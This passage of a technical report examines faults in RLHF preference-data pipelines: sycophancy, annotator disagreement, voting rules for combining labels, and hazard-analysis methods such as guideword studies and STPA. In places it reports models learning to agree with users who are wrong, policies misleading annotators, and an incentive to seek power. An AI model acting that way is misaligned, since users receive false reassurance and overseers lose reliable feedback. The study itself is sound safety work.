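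Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences from an AI model guided by Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive score. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee's team asked a language model to write grading rules for appealing values. The rule for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained under such rules for 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under rules that favoured the opposite values. The team had picked these values because they expected them to cause problems, and the results for 20 random values were mixed.

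Some sycophancy appears only when a model is in use. Bhattacharjee et al. gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a short profile of the user. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time. Adding a matching profile raised the rate for all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A study of the preference pipeline would not find this effect, because it can occur even when the labels are correct.

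### Reducing sycophancy through the data

The right remedy depends on the cause. If annotators reward agreement with users who are wrong, the developer can sort the comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, check which response tends to win in each group, and give more weight to pairs in which a good correction wins. Bhattacharjee's team recommends this, along with a more representative pool of annotators. If the bias comes from which models wrote the responses, the developer can draw the chosen and rejected ones from models that are about equally sycophantic, as Blank's team suggests. One way to do this is to have a judge pick from the answers of many models, which increased sycophancy much less than pairing a large model with a small one. If the bias comes from SFT, the developer also has to audit the SFT examples. Yang's team found that the datasets most closely associated with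 sycophancy were all SFT datasets, often ones built around personas.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) avoids preference labels. The researchers added a statement to ordinary questions in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer, then trained the model to respond as it had to the original questions. This removes the influence of the user's opinion, but it can't correct answers that were already wrong.

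A developer can also correct the reward instead of the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a reward model that scores named behaviours separately, which let the researchers prevent sycophancy from raising a response's score. The resulting model was less sensitive to users' stated opinions. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested another correction by planting a sycophantic phrase in the training data as a misleading clue to quality. The corrected reward model relied on the phrase less than a standard Bradley-Terry model did.

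Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. With a 55% preference for agreement, the penalty is 0.20, which cancels the gap in score. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so the developer needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and error. For the tenant's question, the developer would have to know the rent law where the tenant lives.

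## Disagreement among annotators and how labels are combined

Annotators often disagree, and the developer has to combine their labels into one training signal. The usual methods treat disagreement as error, which works only when an annotator has made a mistake.

### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose one annotator prefers response A, which warns the tenant about eviction, and another prefers response B, which takes the tenant's side. They could disagree for at least four reasons.

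| Cause | In the tenant example | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | One annotator missed the sentence about eviction | The annotator changes the label on a second look, or an expert contradicts it | Allow more time, check facts, combine several labels |
| Ambiguous instructions | The guide doesn't say how to treat an answer that omits a risk | Agreement rises after the developer rewrites the guide | Rewrite the guide |
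| Different readings of "helpful" | One annotator takes it to mean informative, the other comforting | Their written reasons differ, and the gap closes when the question names the quality | Ask about each quality separately |
| Different values | One thinks a worried person needs blunt facts, the other thinks kindness comes first | The gap survives discussion and clear instructions, and fits their other views | Keep both views and decide openly how to treat them |

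Discussion is a good way for annotators to find mistakes. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers themselves compared summaries of online posts. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Much of their disagreement therefore probably came from details that one of them had overlooked, though some researchers may have given in to a confident colleague.

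Rewriting the annotation guide tests whether ambiguity caused a disagreement. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset paper, reports that its researchers and annotators disagreed over whether a wrong answer could be harmless and over topics such as gun control. The researchers blamed the oversimplified choice between "harmful" and "harmless". When they replaced it with 14 categories of harm, agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. However, they accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%, so annotators also had a reason to learn what the researchers thought. Rising agreement about gun control could mean that the question had become clearer or that annotators had stopped giving their own answers.

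*HarmPot* (2024), which rates social media posts for their potential to cause harm offline, illustrates when to stop trying to increase agreement among annotators. Agreement in the first round was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.53 after the team merged overlapping categories and clarified the guide. The team then held group discussions about the remaining disagreements and decided to publish each annotator's labels instead of pushing for more agreement.

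*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) argues that the disagreement left after such a revision is meaningful. Its annotators worked through about 50 pilot samples before the team finalised the guide, and five people then labelled each item. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, which the paper cites as evidence that the instructions were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ on only 3.8% of items.

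Differences in how annotators read a word are harder to detect, because each annotator thinks the instruction is clear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a comparison doesn't help, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. They suggest testing whether groups respond differently to related questions, or asking annotators how they understand the word. A developer can also ask annotators to write down the reasons for their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, researchers used a language model to sort these reasons, and 5.9% mentioned style while 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy. The researchers took the low percentages as a sign that their guidance had kept annotators focused on substance, but annotators swayed by flattery are unlikely to give it as a reason.

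A more direct test is to tell the annotators what "helpful" is meant to mean and ask again. If both now choose A, they had been reading the word differently. If they still disagree after checking the facts, the cause is more likely to be values. Ghafouri and colleagues consider personalisation a suitable response to different values, but say that when readings differ, the developer should improve the question. Personalising in that case would tailor the chatbot to a misunderstanding.

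### How often annotators disagree

Published agreement rates use different measures. The simplest is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, by this measure, Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two responses are equally popular, chance agreement is 50%, so 72% agreement gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.44.

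Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 for *Diverging Preferences*. The developers of both datasets had previously released only combined labels. (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, are a different group.) The table also includes NVIDIA's newer dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and a small test from *SHARD* (2026), in which three people judged each of 50 pairs.

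| Dataset | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | Annotators with one another | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Annotators in the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | A separate group of annotators | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% |
| MultiPref | Annotators with one another | Kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | Annotators with one another | Kappa 0.39 |
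| SHARD, helpfulness | Annotators with one another | Kappa 0.48 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Annotators with one another | Kappa 0.89 |

Most of the kappas in the table give extra weight to large disagreements, so small differences between rows mean little. The 0.89 stands out because the developers measured it after removing much of the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested if annotators chose different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

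| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. The categories support this, since reasonable people can want different amounts of detail. But two responses can differ in length without that being why annotators disagreed, and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes (kappa about 0.6). Unclear prompts also need a different remedy from unclear annotation instructions. When a user asks a chatbot to "pretend you are a postgresql server", a better annotation guide can't show annotators what the user wanted,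 but the chatbot could ask the user.

AI judges can appear more reliable than people on contested questions. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people assessed chatbot responses. An AI judge agreed more closely with their average score (0.58) than each person did with the average of the others (0.32). The paper presents this as support for the AI judge, but a judge that always predicts the middle view would also score well, even where people's views differ sharply.

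### What voting does to errors

If annotators make independent mistakes, voting removes some of them. Suppose each annotator picks the wrong response 30% of the time. A majority of three is wrong when two or all three of them err:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If three annotators each mislabel 30% of comparisons and their errors are independent, majority voting cuts the error rate to 21.6%. If all three make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned the same false rule about rent, the rate stays at 30%.

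Most groups of annotators fall somewhere in between. The formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied to annotators under strain shows how many independent annotators n people are worth when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ten annotators and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent annotators is 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7. Hiring more people cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes.

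OpenAI's summarisation project tested voting. A single annotator matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three annotators matched it 77% of the time. The annotators' errors seem to have been largely independent of one another. If annotators and researchers all made independent errors, and every comparison was equally hard, the figure for three annotators would be about 78%. It would be 81% if the researchers were always right, but they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The test can't detect mistakes that annotators and researchers shared. Despite the improvement from voting, the project usually collected one label per comparison, because collecting three would have meant a third as many comparisons for the same work.

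When annotators disagree because their preferences differ, not because some of them made mistakes, majority voting makes the majority's preference look stronger than it is. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one. A reward model trained on individual labels would score the blunt answer 0.41 higher. If the developer instead uses the majority vote of five annotators for each comparison, the blunt answer wins 68% of the time and its lead grows to 0.77.

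Zhang and colleagues found that reward models score one response clearly higher than the other even in contested pairs, where annotators disagree about which is better. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, gave the two responses scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. In MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed.

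### Filtering out disagreement

Developers often remove disagreement before they combine the labels. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in unusual detail. Three annotators rated each response, and two more joined if the ratings were far apart. Samples averaged 3.41 annotators, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra pair. The team clarified the annotation guide, kept the three ratings closest to one another and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.47 to 0.71. It reached 0.79 after the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which ratings still differed by more than two points. In all, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of the annotations.

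Some of this increase would have happened even if the labels had not improved. Suppose five people each choose between A and B by tossing a coin. At least three of them must choose the same response, so keeping the three labels that agree most produces perfect agreement from random choices. On a scale with more options, the three labels would not always match exactly, but selecting them this way still raises agreement. A developer should therefore report agreement both before and after filtering.

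HelpSteer3-Preference uses a similar filter. It dropped samples with large remaining disagreements because the task might be "overly subjective" or annotators might have missed something. It also excluded pairs with an average preference of zero from reward-model training. Pairs that divide annotators evenly are therefore likely to be excluded, whether the annotators disagree because of carelessness or because they hold different values.

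It is unclear whether such filtering improves the reward model. The HelpSteer2 model had the best score at the time on a public benchmark, but that benchmark has one correct choice per pair, so it doesn't measure whether the filter made the model worse where people reasonably differ. OpenAI's summarisation team found that its attempts to filter data generally made the reward model less accurate. Including labels that annotators had marked as less confident worked better than omitting them, and dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help.

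### The hidden Borda count

Many pipelines pool everyone's labels and fit a reward model to them, without first holding a vote on each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this also amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks each response by its average win rate against all the others.

The result concerns "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as who the annotator is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labels as well as possible, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

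average win rate of y = average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z)))

Raising a response's score always raises the right-hand side, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score. Real reward models only approximate these conditions.

Suppose three answers to the tenant all give the same correct warning. Answer A is blunt, B is brief but kind, and C is long and very gentle. Sixty percent of the annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other forty percent rank them B, C, A.

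| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Annotators prefer A to each rival by 60% to 40%, but B has the highest average win rate and gets the highest score. The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. With these scores, the reward model predicts that only 42% of annotators would choose A over B, when 60% do. If the developer removes C, A gets the highest score.

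The outcome depends on which answers the developer sampled. If the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from a model that writes only these three kinds, B gets the highest score whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the samples. C's share can rise above a fifth without any change in people's preferences, if the model becomes wordier or the developer includes several near-copies of C. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many versions of the same answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others in the sample, but the developer then has to define resemblance.

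B is arguably a good choice because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last. Critics of the Borda count usually object that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. It also ignores how strongly annotators feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Trained on these users' labels, the chatbot would mention the grants less, which would save most users a little time but could leave others unable to afford college. The same paper proves that no method can always identify the response with the greatest average benefit from such comparisons alone.

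Annotators can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60% who prefer A falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but users who want to promote a cause might.

### Guidewords for filtering and combining

The table applies three guidewords to the filtering and combining nodes, using only the parameters in the original node table.

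| Fault | Node | Guideword + parameter | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses mistakes that most annotators share | Quality filtering | PART OF + grounds for rejection | Prompted only with knowledge |
| The filter drops contested comparisons along with careless labels | Quality filtering | AS WELL AS + grounds for rejection | Prompted directly |
| The filter rejects people for unusual views instead of carelessness | Quality filtering | OTHER THAN + grounds for rejection | Prompted directly |
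| The combined label doesn't show how the votes split | Combining labels | PART OF + detail kept | Prompted directly |
| The pool mixes labels that answer different questions | Combining labels | AS WELL AS + detail kept | Prompted only with knowledge |
| People who label more count for more | Combining labels | OTHER THAN + weight of each annotator | Prompted directly |
| The winner depends on which responses the developer sampled | None | None | Not prompted |

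Anthropic's early dataset mixed two questions. For one part, annotators picked the more helpful response, and for the other they picked the more harmful one, which was then treated as the rejected response. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the response itself could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two together. On prompts designed to get around safety training, a reward model trained on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, while one trained on both sets did so 25.1% of the time. A guideword team would need to know that the pool contained two kinds of label, but the prompt about "detail kept" gives them little hint of this.

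Applying the guidewords does not reveal the Borda effect because no parameter describes the rule that combines the labels. If "combining rule" were added as a parameter, analysts could apply OTHER THAN to it and ask whether the pipeline follows the rule the developer has in mind. Someone would still have to know how fitting a reward model combines divided opinions.

Whether losing a minority's view counts as a deviation depends on the intent. If the developer states that the majority should decide, ignoring the 40% who dislike A is not a deviation, and neither is the chatbot's failure to mention Pell Grants. But ordinary pooling can violate majority rule. In the example, B gets the top score even though A wins every majority contest. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would fix this. Halpern and colleagues show that this step turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule,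 which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

The team should also ask which annotators the developer counts when it refers to a majority, since a filter that removes dissenting annotators changes who votes. A more careful intent could limit what a majority may decide, for example by ruling out any vote that removes information a minority of users depends on. Losing the Pell Grant advice would then count as a deviation.

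### Other ways to combine labels

The simplest change is to keep every annotator's label, with an anonymous identifier, alongside the combined label. This costs little if several people have already judged each pair, but much more if the developer has to pay for extra labels. Identifiers are useful because a 50–50 split can mean that nobody cares or that two groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish these cases, but two can under certain assumptions. Strength of preference is also worth keeping. Afsharrad and colleagues criticise developers who weight it by hand, such as by counting a strong preference three times as much as a slight one. Their model for graded labels predicts the grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

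Keeping every annotator's label doesn't preserve their disagreement if the reward model still reduces the labels to one score. When Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on every individual label, the models were no better than chance at identifying contested pairs. They then trained a model to predict an average score and a spread for each response. Given one contested and one uncontested pair from MultiPref, this model identified the contested one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for a standard model trained on majority labels. It was as good as the standard model at predicting which response people preferred.

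The developer then has to decide how to handle the spread in scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each response by a pessimistic estimate of its score, so that a response some annotators would strongly dislike ranked low. For one version of their model, this cut how often it preferred harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. This method could also suppress advice that a few users badly need if most users find it irrelevant.

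Another approach is to have a jury rank the responses to each prompt and to combine the rankings by a rule that the developer chooses openly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends drawing on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. In one of its examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three respectable rules produce three different winners. Arrow's theorem shows that no way of combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person decides everything. Choosing a rule therefore still requires a value judgement, which the developer has to state. Using a jury also multiplies the cost of each label. To save money, the paper suggests training a model to predict how different people would rate a response and combining the predictions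 for a representative population. Any group whose views the model predicts badly would then be badly represented.

The choice of rule also affects how easily people can manipulate the result. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, two annotators rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The third annotator can lower the average from 5 to 4 by giving a 0 instead, but the median stays at 6.

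*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula can score response B above response A even though every annotator prefers A. The proof covers models that score a response by adding up weighted features. Such a model has to use the same weights for all comparisons, and the weights that best fit the rest of the data may get this pair wrong. Taking majority votes first doesn't prevent this. Ge and colleagues designed a rule, based on Copeland's voting rule, that respects unanimous preferences and also follows the majority whenever a single ranking can satisfy every majority preference.

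The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common. It also relies on fixed features, whereas developers usually train the whole model. Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer models. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that the assumptions fit a small set of written principles, each acting as a voter, better than they fit human annotators. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing these requirements on a reward model.

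Nash learning trains the policy, without using scores, to do as well as possible against whichever rival policy people would most prefer to it. Halpern and colleagues report that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons, it has essentially the smallest worst-case loss of average benefit. When majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it produces a mixture of answers. But if one answer beats all the others, it gives only that answer. In the tenant example it would always give A, so 40% of people would always get the answer they like least.

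*Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly objects to methods that collect diverse preferences but still train the model towards a single answer, since several answers may be acceptable. Personalisation avoids this by learning each user's preferences from a few of their choices, or by training several reward models and matching users to them. It needs data about individuals, and Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. It could also increase sycophancy, since the model may learn that a user likes agreement. A developer can reduce these risks by limiting what users may change. For example, the tenant could choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one, but both would include the warning about eviction.

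## What a guideword study can miss

A developer who uses a guideword study to keep faults out of a chatbot relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The pipeline divides into nodes whose intents the team can agree on.
2. Every serious failure is a deviation at some node.
3. The guidewords reach every deviation.
4. The team recognises the deviations that matter.
5. The findings change what the developer does.

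If all five premises held without exception, the study would prevent every serious failure. It can still be worthwhile if they are only mostly true, but even a few exceptions to each can add up to many missed faults. If each premise held for 90% of serious faults, independently of the others, the study would prevent 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of them.

### What the map leaves out

Teams seem to have little trouble dividing a process into steps. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two hospital teams that each ran an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. A researcher who spent two weeks shadowing ward pharmacists arrived at the same main steps as both teams. Agreeing on intents is harder, as we saw with the three accounts of what a preference label should record. A team that can't agree can examine a node under two intents and compare the deviations.

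A more serious objection to the first premise is that the design description may omit the source of a hazard. IEC warns that a study considers only what the description includes. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes an example from a London service whose pharmacists manage patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two teams looked for risks using a diagram of the tasks under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between this service and others, such as their family doctors, but those risks were largely absent from both teams' results. One team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the topic aside because it didn't fit the session's structure, and it never reached the final list.

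A preference pipeline has similar boundaries. The vendor that hires the annotators sets its own rules about pay and dismissal, and the eight nodes in the worked example stop when the labels reach training. Potts and colleagues advise teams to record issues that seem out of scope and to review the boundary regularly. A preference team can also compare its map with past incidents before the first meeting. These precautions make the first premise reasonably safe.

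### When every node does its job

Suppose a developer updates its chatbot every month using comparisons its users make. At first, 55% of users prefer gentle answers and 45% prefer blunt ones. They all choose honestly and are equally likely to respond. The developer has decided that users' tastes should set the tone, so the chatbot becomes gentler. After each update, a tenth of the remaining users who prefer blunt answers leave, and nobody else does.

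| Updates so far | Users who prefer gentle answers | Score advantage of a gentle answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 78% | 1.25 |

The warning about eviction may come later and sound milder with every update, because the people who would have objected have left. This can happen even when no user's taste has changed, the labels are honest and recent, the filter removes only careless labels, and the pool represents the chatbot's current users.

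*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a related loop that can occur even if nobody leaves. When a developer collects feedback on the policy's own responses, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the next round of data, and features that it underrates disappear. The errors build up, and once the policy stops producing alternatives, feedback can no longer easily correct them.

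System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed for failures of this kind. Leveson, who developed the method, explains the theory behind it in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). A controller (a person, organisation or program) acts on a process and uses feedback about the result to update its model of the process's state. If that model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even though no component has failed.

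The analysis has four steps. The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a tenant's eviction after following the chatbot's advice, and the hazard is a policy that plays down serious risks. They then draw the control structure: the developer updates the policy, the policy answers users, and the users' choices return to the developer. Next, they ask how each control action could be unsafe, under four headings:

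| Heading | Unsafe version of "update the policy" |
|---|---|
| Not providing the action causes a hazard | The developer leaves a policy in use after learning that its warnings are too mild |
| Providing the action causes a hazard | The developer trains on the choices of users who remain after others have left |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The developer releases the next update before checking who left after the last one |
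| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The developer keeps shifting the tone in the same direction for ten updates |

Finally, the analysts ask why the developer might do these things. In this case, the developer believes the comparisons represent the people it wants to serve, and it receives no feedback from anyone who has left. One remedy is to have a fixed panel judge every update, whether or not its members still use the chatbot.

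The four headings resemble guidewords, but the analysts apply them to an action within a loop, along with the circumstances that make the action dangerous. A guideword team could reach the same finding by treating the whole loop as a node. It could also define the users in its design intent as everyone the chatbot is meant to serve, so that OTHER THAN + who responds would point to the departures. Both approaches require someone to suspect the loop beforehand. IEC says that a team can overcome the problem by carrying the implications of a deviation from one part to the next, but that in practice teams frequently don't. The second premise is therefore false as a general claim.

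### Does STPA find more?

STPA can be applied to AI systems with few changes. *From Silos to Systems* applies it to a linear regression model that predicts infection in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system and a text-to-image generator. The paper draws on these analyses to develop PHASE, a guideline for analysts with no training in system safety. It reports that PHASE helps analysts detect hazards that build up from separate small problems, take account of social causes, trace each harm to someone who can reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards. These conclusions come from the researchers' reflections on their own analyses, without a comparison group.

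Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) had to change the method more in *RL-STPA*, because their example, a simulated delivery drone, is steered by a neural network whose control logic an analyst can't read. They divided the flight into phases and tested the drone under changing conditions. It got past a tree every time in still air, but only 55% of the time in a wind of 9 metres a second and 40% at 18. Even in still air it came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre minimum, which the success rate didn't show. The team added wind to the drone's training but has not yet reported whether this helped. A chatbot developer could test a policy in the same way, for example by varying how firmly the tenant insists on being right, but only after paying for the labels and the training.

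The best-known direct comparison of HAZOP and STPA is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson summarises. Before a fertiliser plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team examined its carbon dioxide removal system and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when a reactor shut down, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire anticipated its causes with less than half the people and in less than half the time.

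The researchers chose a plant where the HAZOP had already missed something, so HAZOP was bound to fail on that incident, while STPA could only match it or do better. A fairer comparison would include incidents chosen without regard to which method had missed them. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) claims more broadly that, in every evaluation, STPA found everything the older methods found and more.

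Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, found a smaller difference. Two small teams analysed self-driving vehicles that move containers around a port, one using HAZOP and the other STPA. They spent similar amounts of time and identified mostly similar scenarios. Both methods worked well for commands that came late or in the wrong order. The main difference was that STPA also covers harm from a system that works as designed. The teams had agreed on the system description, and they compared the methods by impression rather than by counting hazards. A preference data team has good reason to add a short STPA of its feedback loops, but the evidence doesn't justify replacing the guideword study with it.

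### How far the guidewords reach

OTHER THAN can describe almost any fault, so in a sense the third premise is trivially true. But a word that broad gives the team little help, so the study then depends on the fourth premise, that the team will recognise what matters.

Combinations of deviations are a more definite gap. A 2015 critique of HAZOP by Baybutt, which Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* summarises, lists multiple, compound and repeated deviations among the method's difficulties, along with the limitations of the guidewords themselves. Teams take deviations one at a time because discussing every pair would take too long. The 150 meaningful prompts assumed in the worked example form 11,175 pairs, which would take about 1,860 hours at ten minutes each. A team can reduce this by pairing only the deviations that affect the same people or labels, such as narrow recruitment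 and a filter that removes dissent.

The faults graded in the previous four sections suggest that the guidewords reach quite far. Of those 27 faults, they prompted 13 directly and 11 only with knowledge, leaving three that they didn't prompt at all. But hindsight probably inflates those grades. Casper and colleagues' survey offers a more independent list, because they compiled it without guidewords in mind. It contains 23 challenges, ten of which concern human feedback:

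| Challenge | Closest prompt | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Finding representative people who give good feedback | PART OF + expertise | Prompted only with knowledge |
| Annotators hold harmful opinions | None | Not prompted |
| An annotator poisons the data | REVERSE + recorded choice | Prompted only with knowledge |
| Annotators make mistakes through haste or inattention | LESS + time spent | Prompted directly |
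| Annotators can't see everything relevant | PART OF + grounds of the judgement | Prompted directly |
| The task is too hard for annotators to judge | LESS + expertise | Prompted directly |
| The model misleads annotators | OTHER THAN + grounds of the judgement | Prompted only with knowledge |
| The prompts give a biased sample | PART OF + range of topics | Prompted directly |
| Better feedback costs more | None | Not prompted |
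| Each form of feedback loses information | PART OF + recorded choice | Prompted only with knowledge |

A guideword study can miss harmful opinions because the intent is informed choice, which permits any opinion that better information wouldn't change. A written standard that ruled out prejudice would make such opinions deviations. The study can also miss the trade-off between cost and quality, which isn't a deviation because the developer accepts it when setting the budget.

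The last row shows what "with knowledge" can involve. A team could easily notice that a choice between A and B doesn't record how much better the chosen response is. Casper and colleagues give an example of why this matters. Suppose annotators always value one kind of response at 1. They value another kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, because they overlook its merits. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, although the second has a higher average value of 4.

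The other 13 challenges concern the reward model and the policy:

| Challenges | Number | Prompted directly | Prompted only with knowledge | Not prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| The reward model | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The policy | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Training both together | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 5 | 13 |

The guidewords lead a team to eight of the ten feedback challenges but only two of the other 13. One of those two is the difficulty of fitting many people's values into a single reward model, which a team that knows how reward models work can find from PART OF + detail kept. The other is judging how often to collect fresh labels, which follows directly from LATE + age of the labels.

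Most of the misses occur because the map's eight nodes end before training, so the study doesn't cover a reward model that learns the wrong lesson from correct labels. Adding nodes for the reward model and the policy would let the study cover several of these challenges, though probably not all. Casper and colleagues also list the incentive for trained agents to seek power, which can arise even when every step of training works as intended.

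Hindsight also affects this tally, because anyone drawing up a node table in 2026 may already know the contents of a 2023 survey. Another grader could reasonably rate several rows one grade higher or lower.

### What teams overlook

The fourth premise has been tested more directly, mostly in hospitals. Shebl and colleagues compared the antibiotic teams' results with incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine involved a dose that a patient never received, which was the most commonly reported type of failure and one that neither team had listed. The reports were already in the hospitals' database when the teams met.

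The two teams also found mostly different problems. Each listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. The warfarin teams' results also differed. Potts and colleagues matched the teams by profession and gave them the same facilitators, but one used SWIFT for two hours and the other used a form of FMEA for six. The SWIFT team identified 61 risks and the FMEA team 72. Fewer than half of each team's risks appeared on the other's list, even counting partial matches.

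None of these teams ran a HAZOP, so the figures are only indirect evidence about guidewords. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, cite earlier experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP found 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, says that a competent team with good documents will find nearly all the major accident scenarios, and that omissions usually occur because the client declined to have start-up and similar procedures studied. This claim depends on demanding conditions, and the company has an interest in making it.

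### Estimating what remains

Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. Two independent teams make a rough estimate possible, using a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist tags some animals, releases them, and later checks how many of a second catch have tags. Caseley and colleagues treat one team's hazards as the tagged animals and the other's as the second catch:

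estimated total = (first team's hazards × second team's hazards) / hazards found by both

Suppose two teams analyze the same preference data pipeline. The first finds 40 faults and the second finds 36, including 24 that the first also found. The second team therefore found 60% of the first team's faults. If it also found 60% of all faults, the total is 36 / 0.6 = 60. Together the teams found 40 + 36 − 24 = 52, so both missed about eight.

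Here is the same calculation for the real teams, with partial matches in the warfarin service counted as half:

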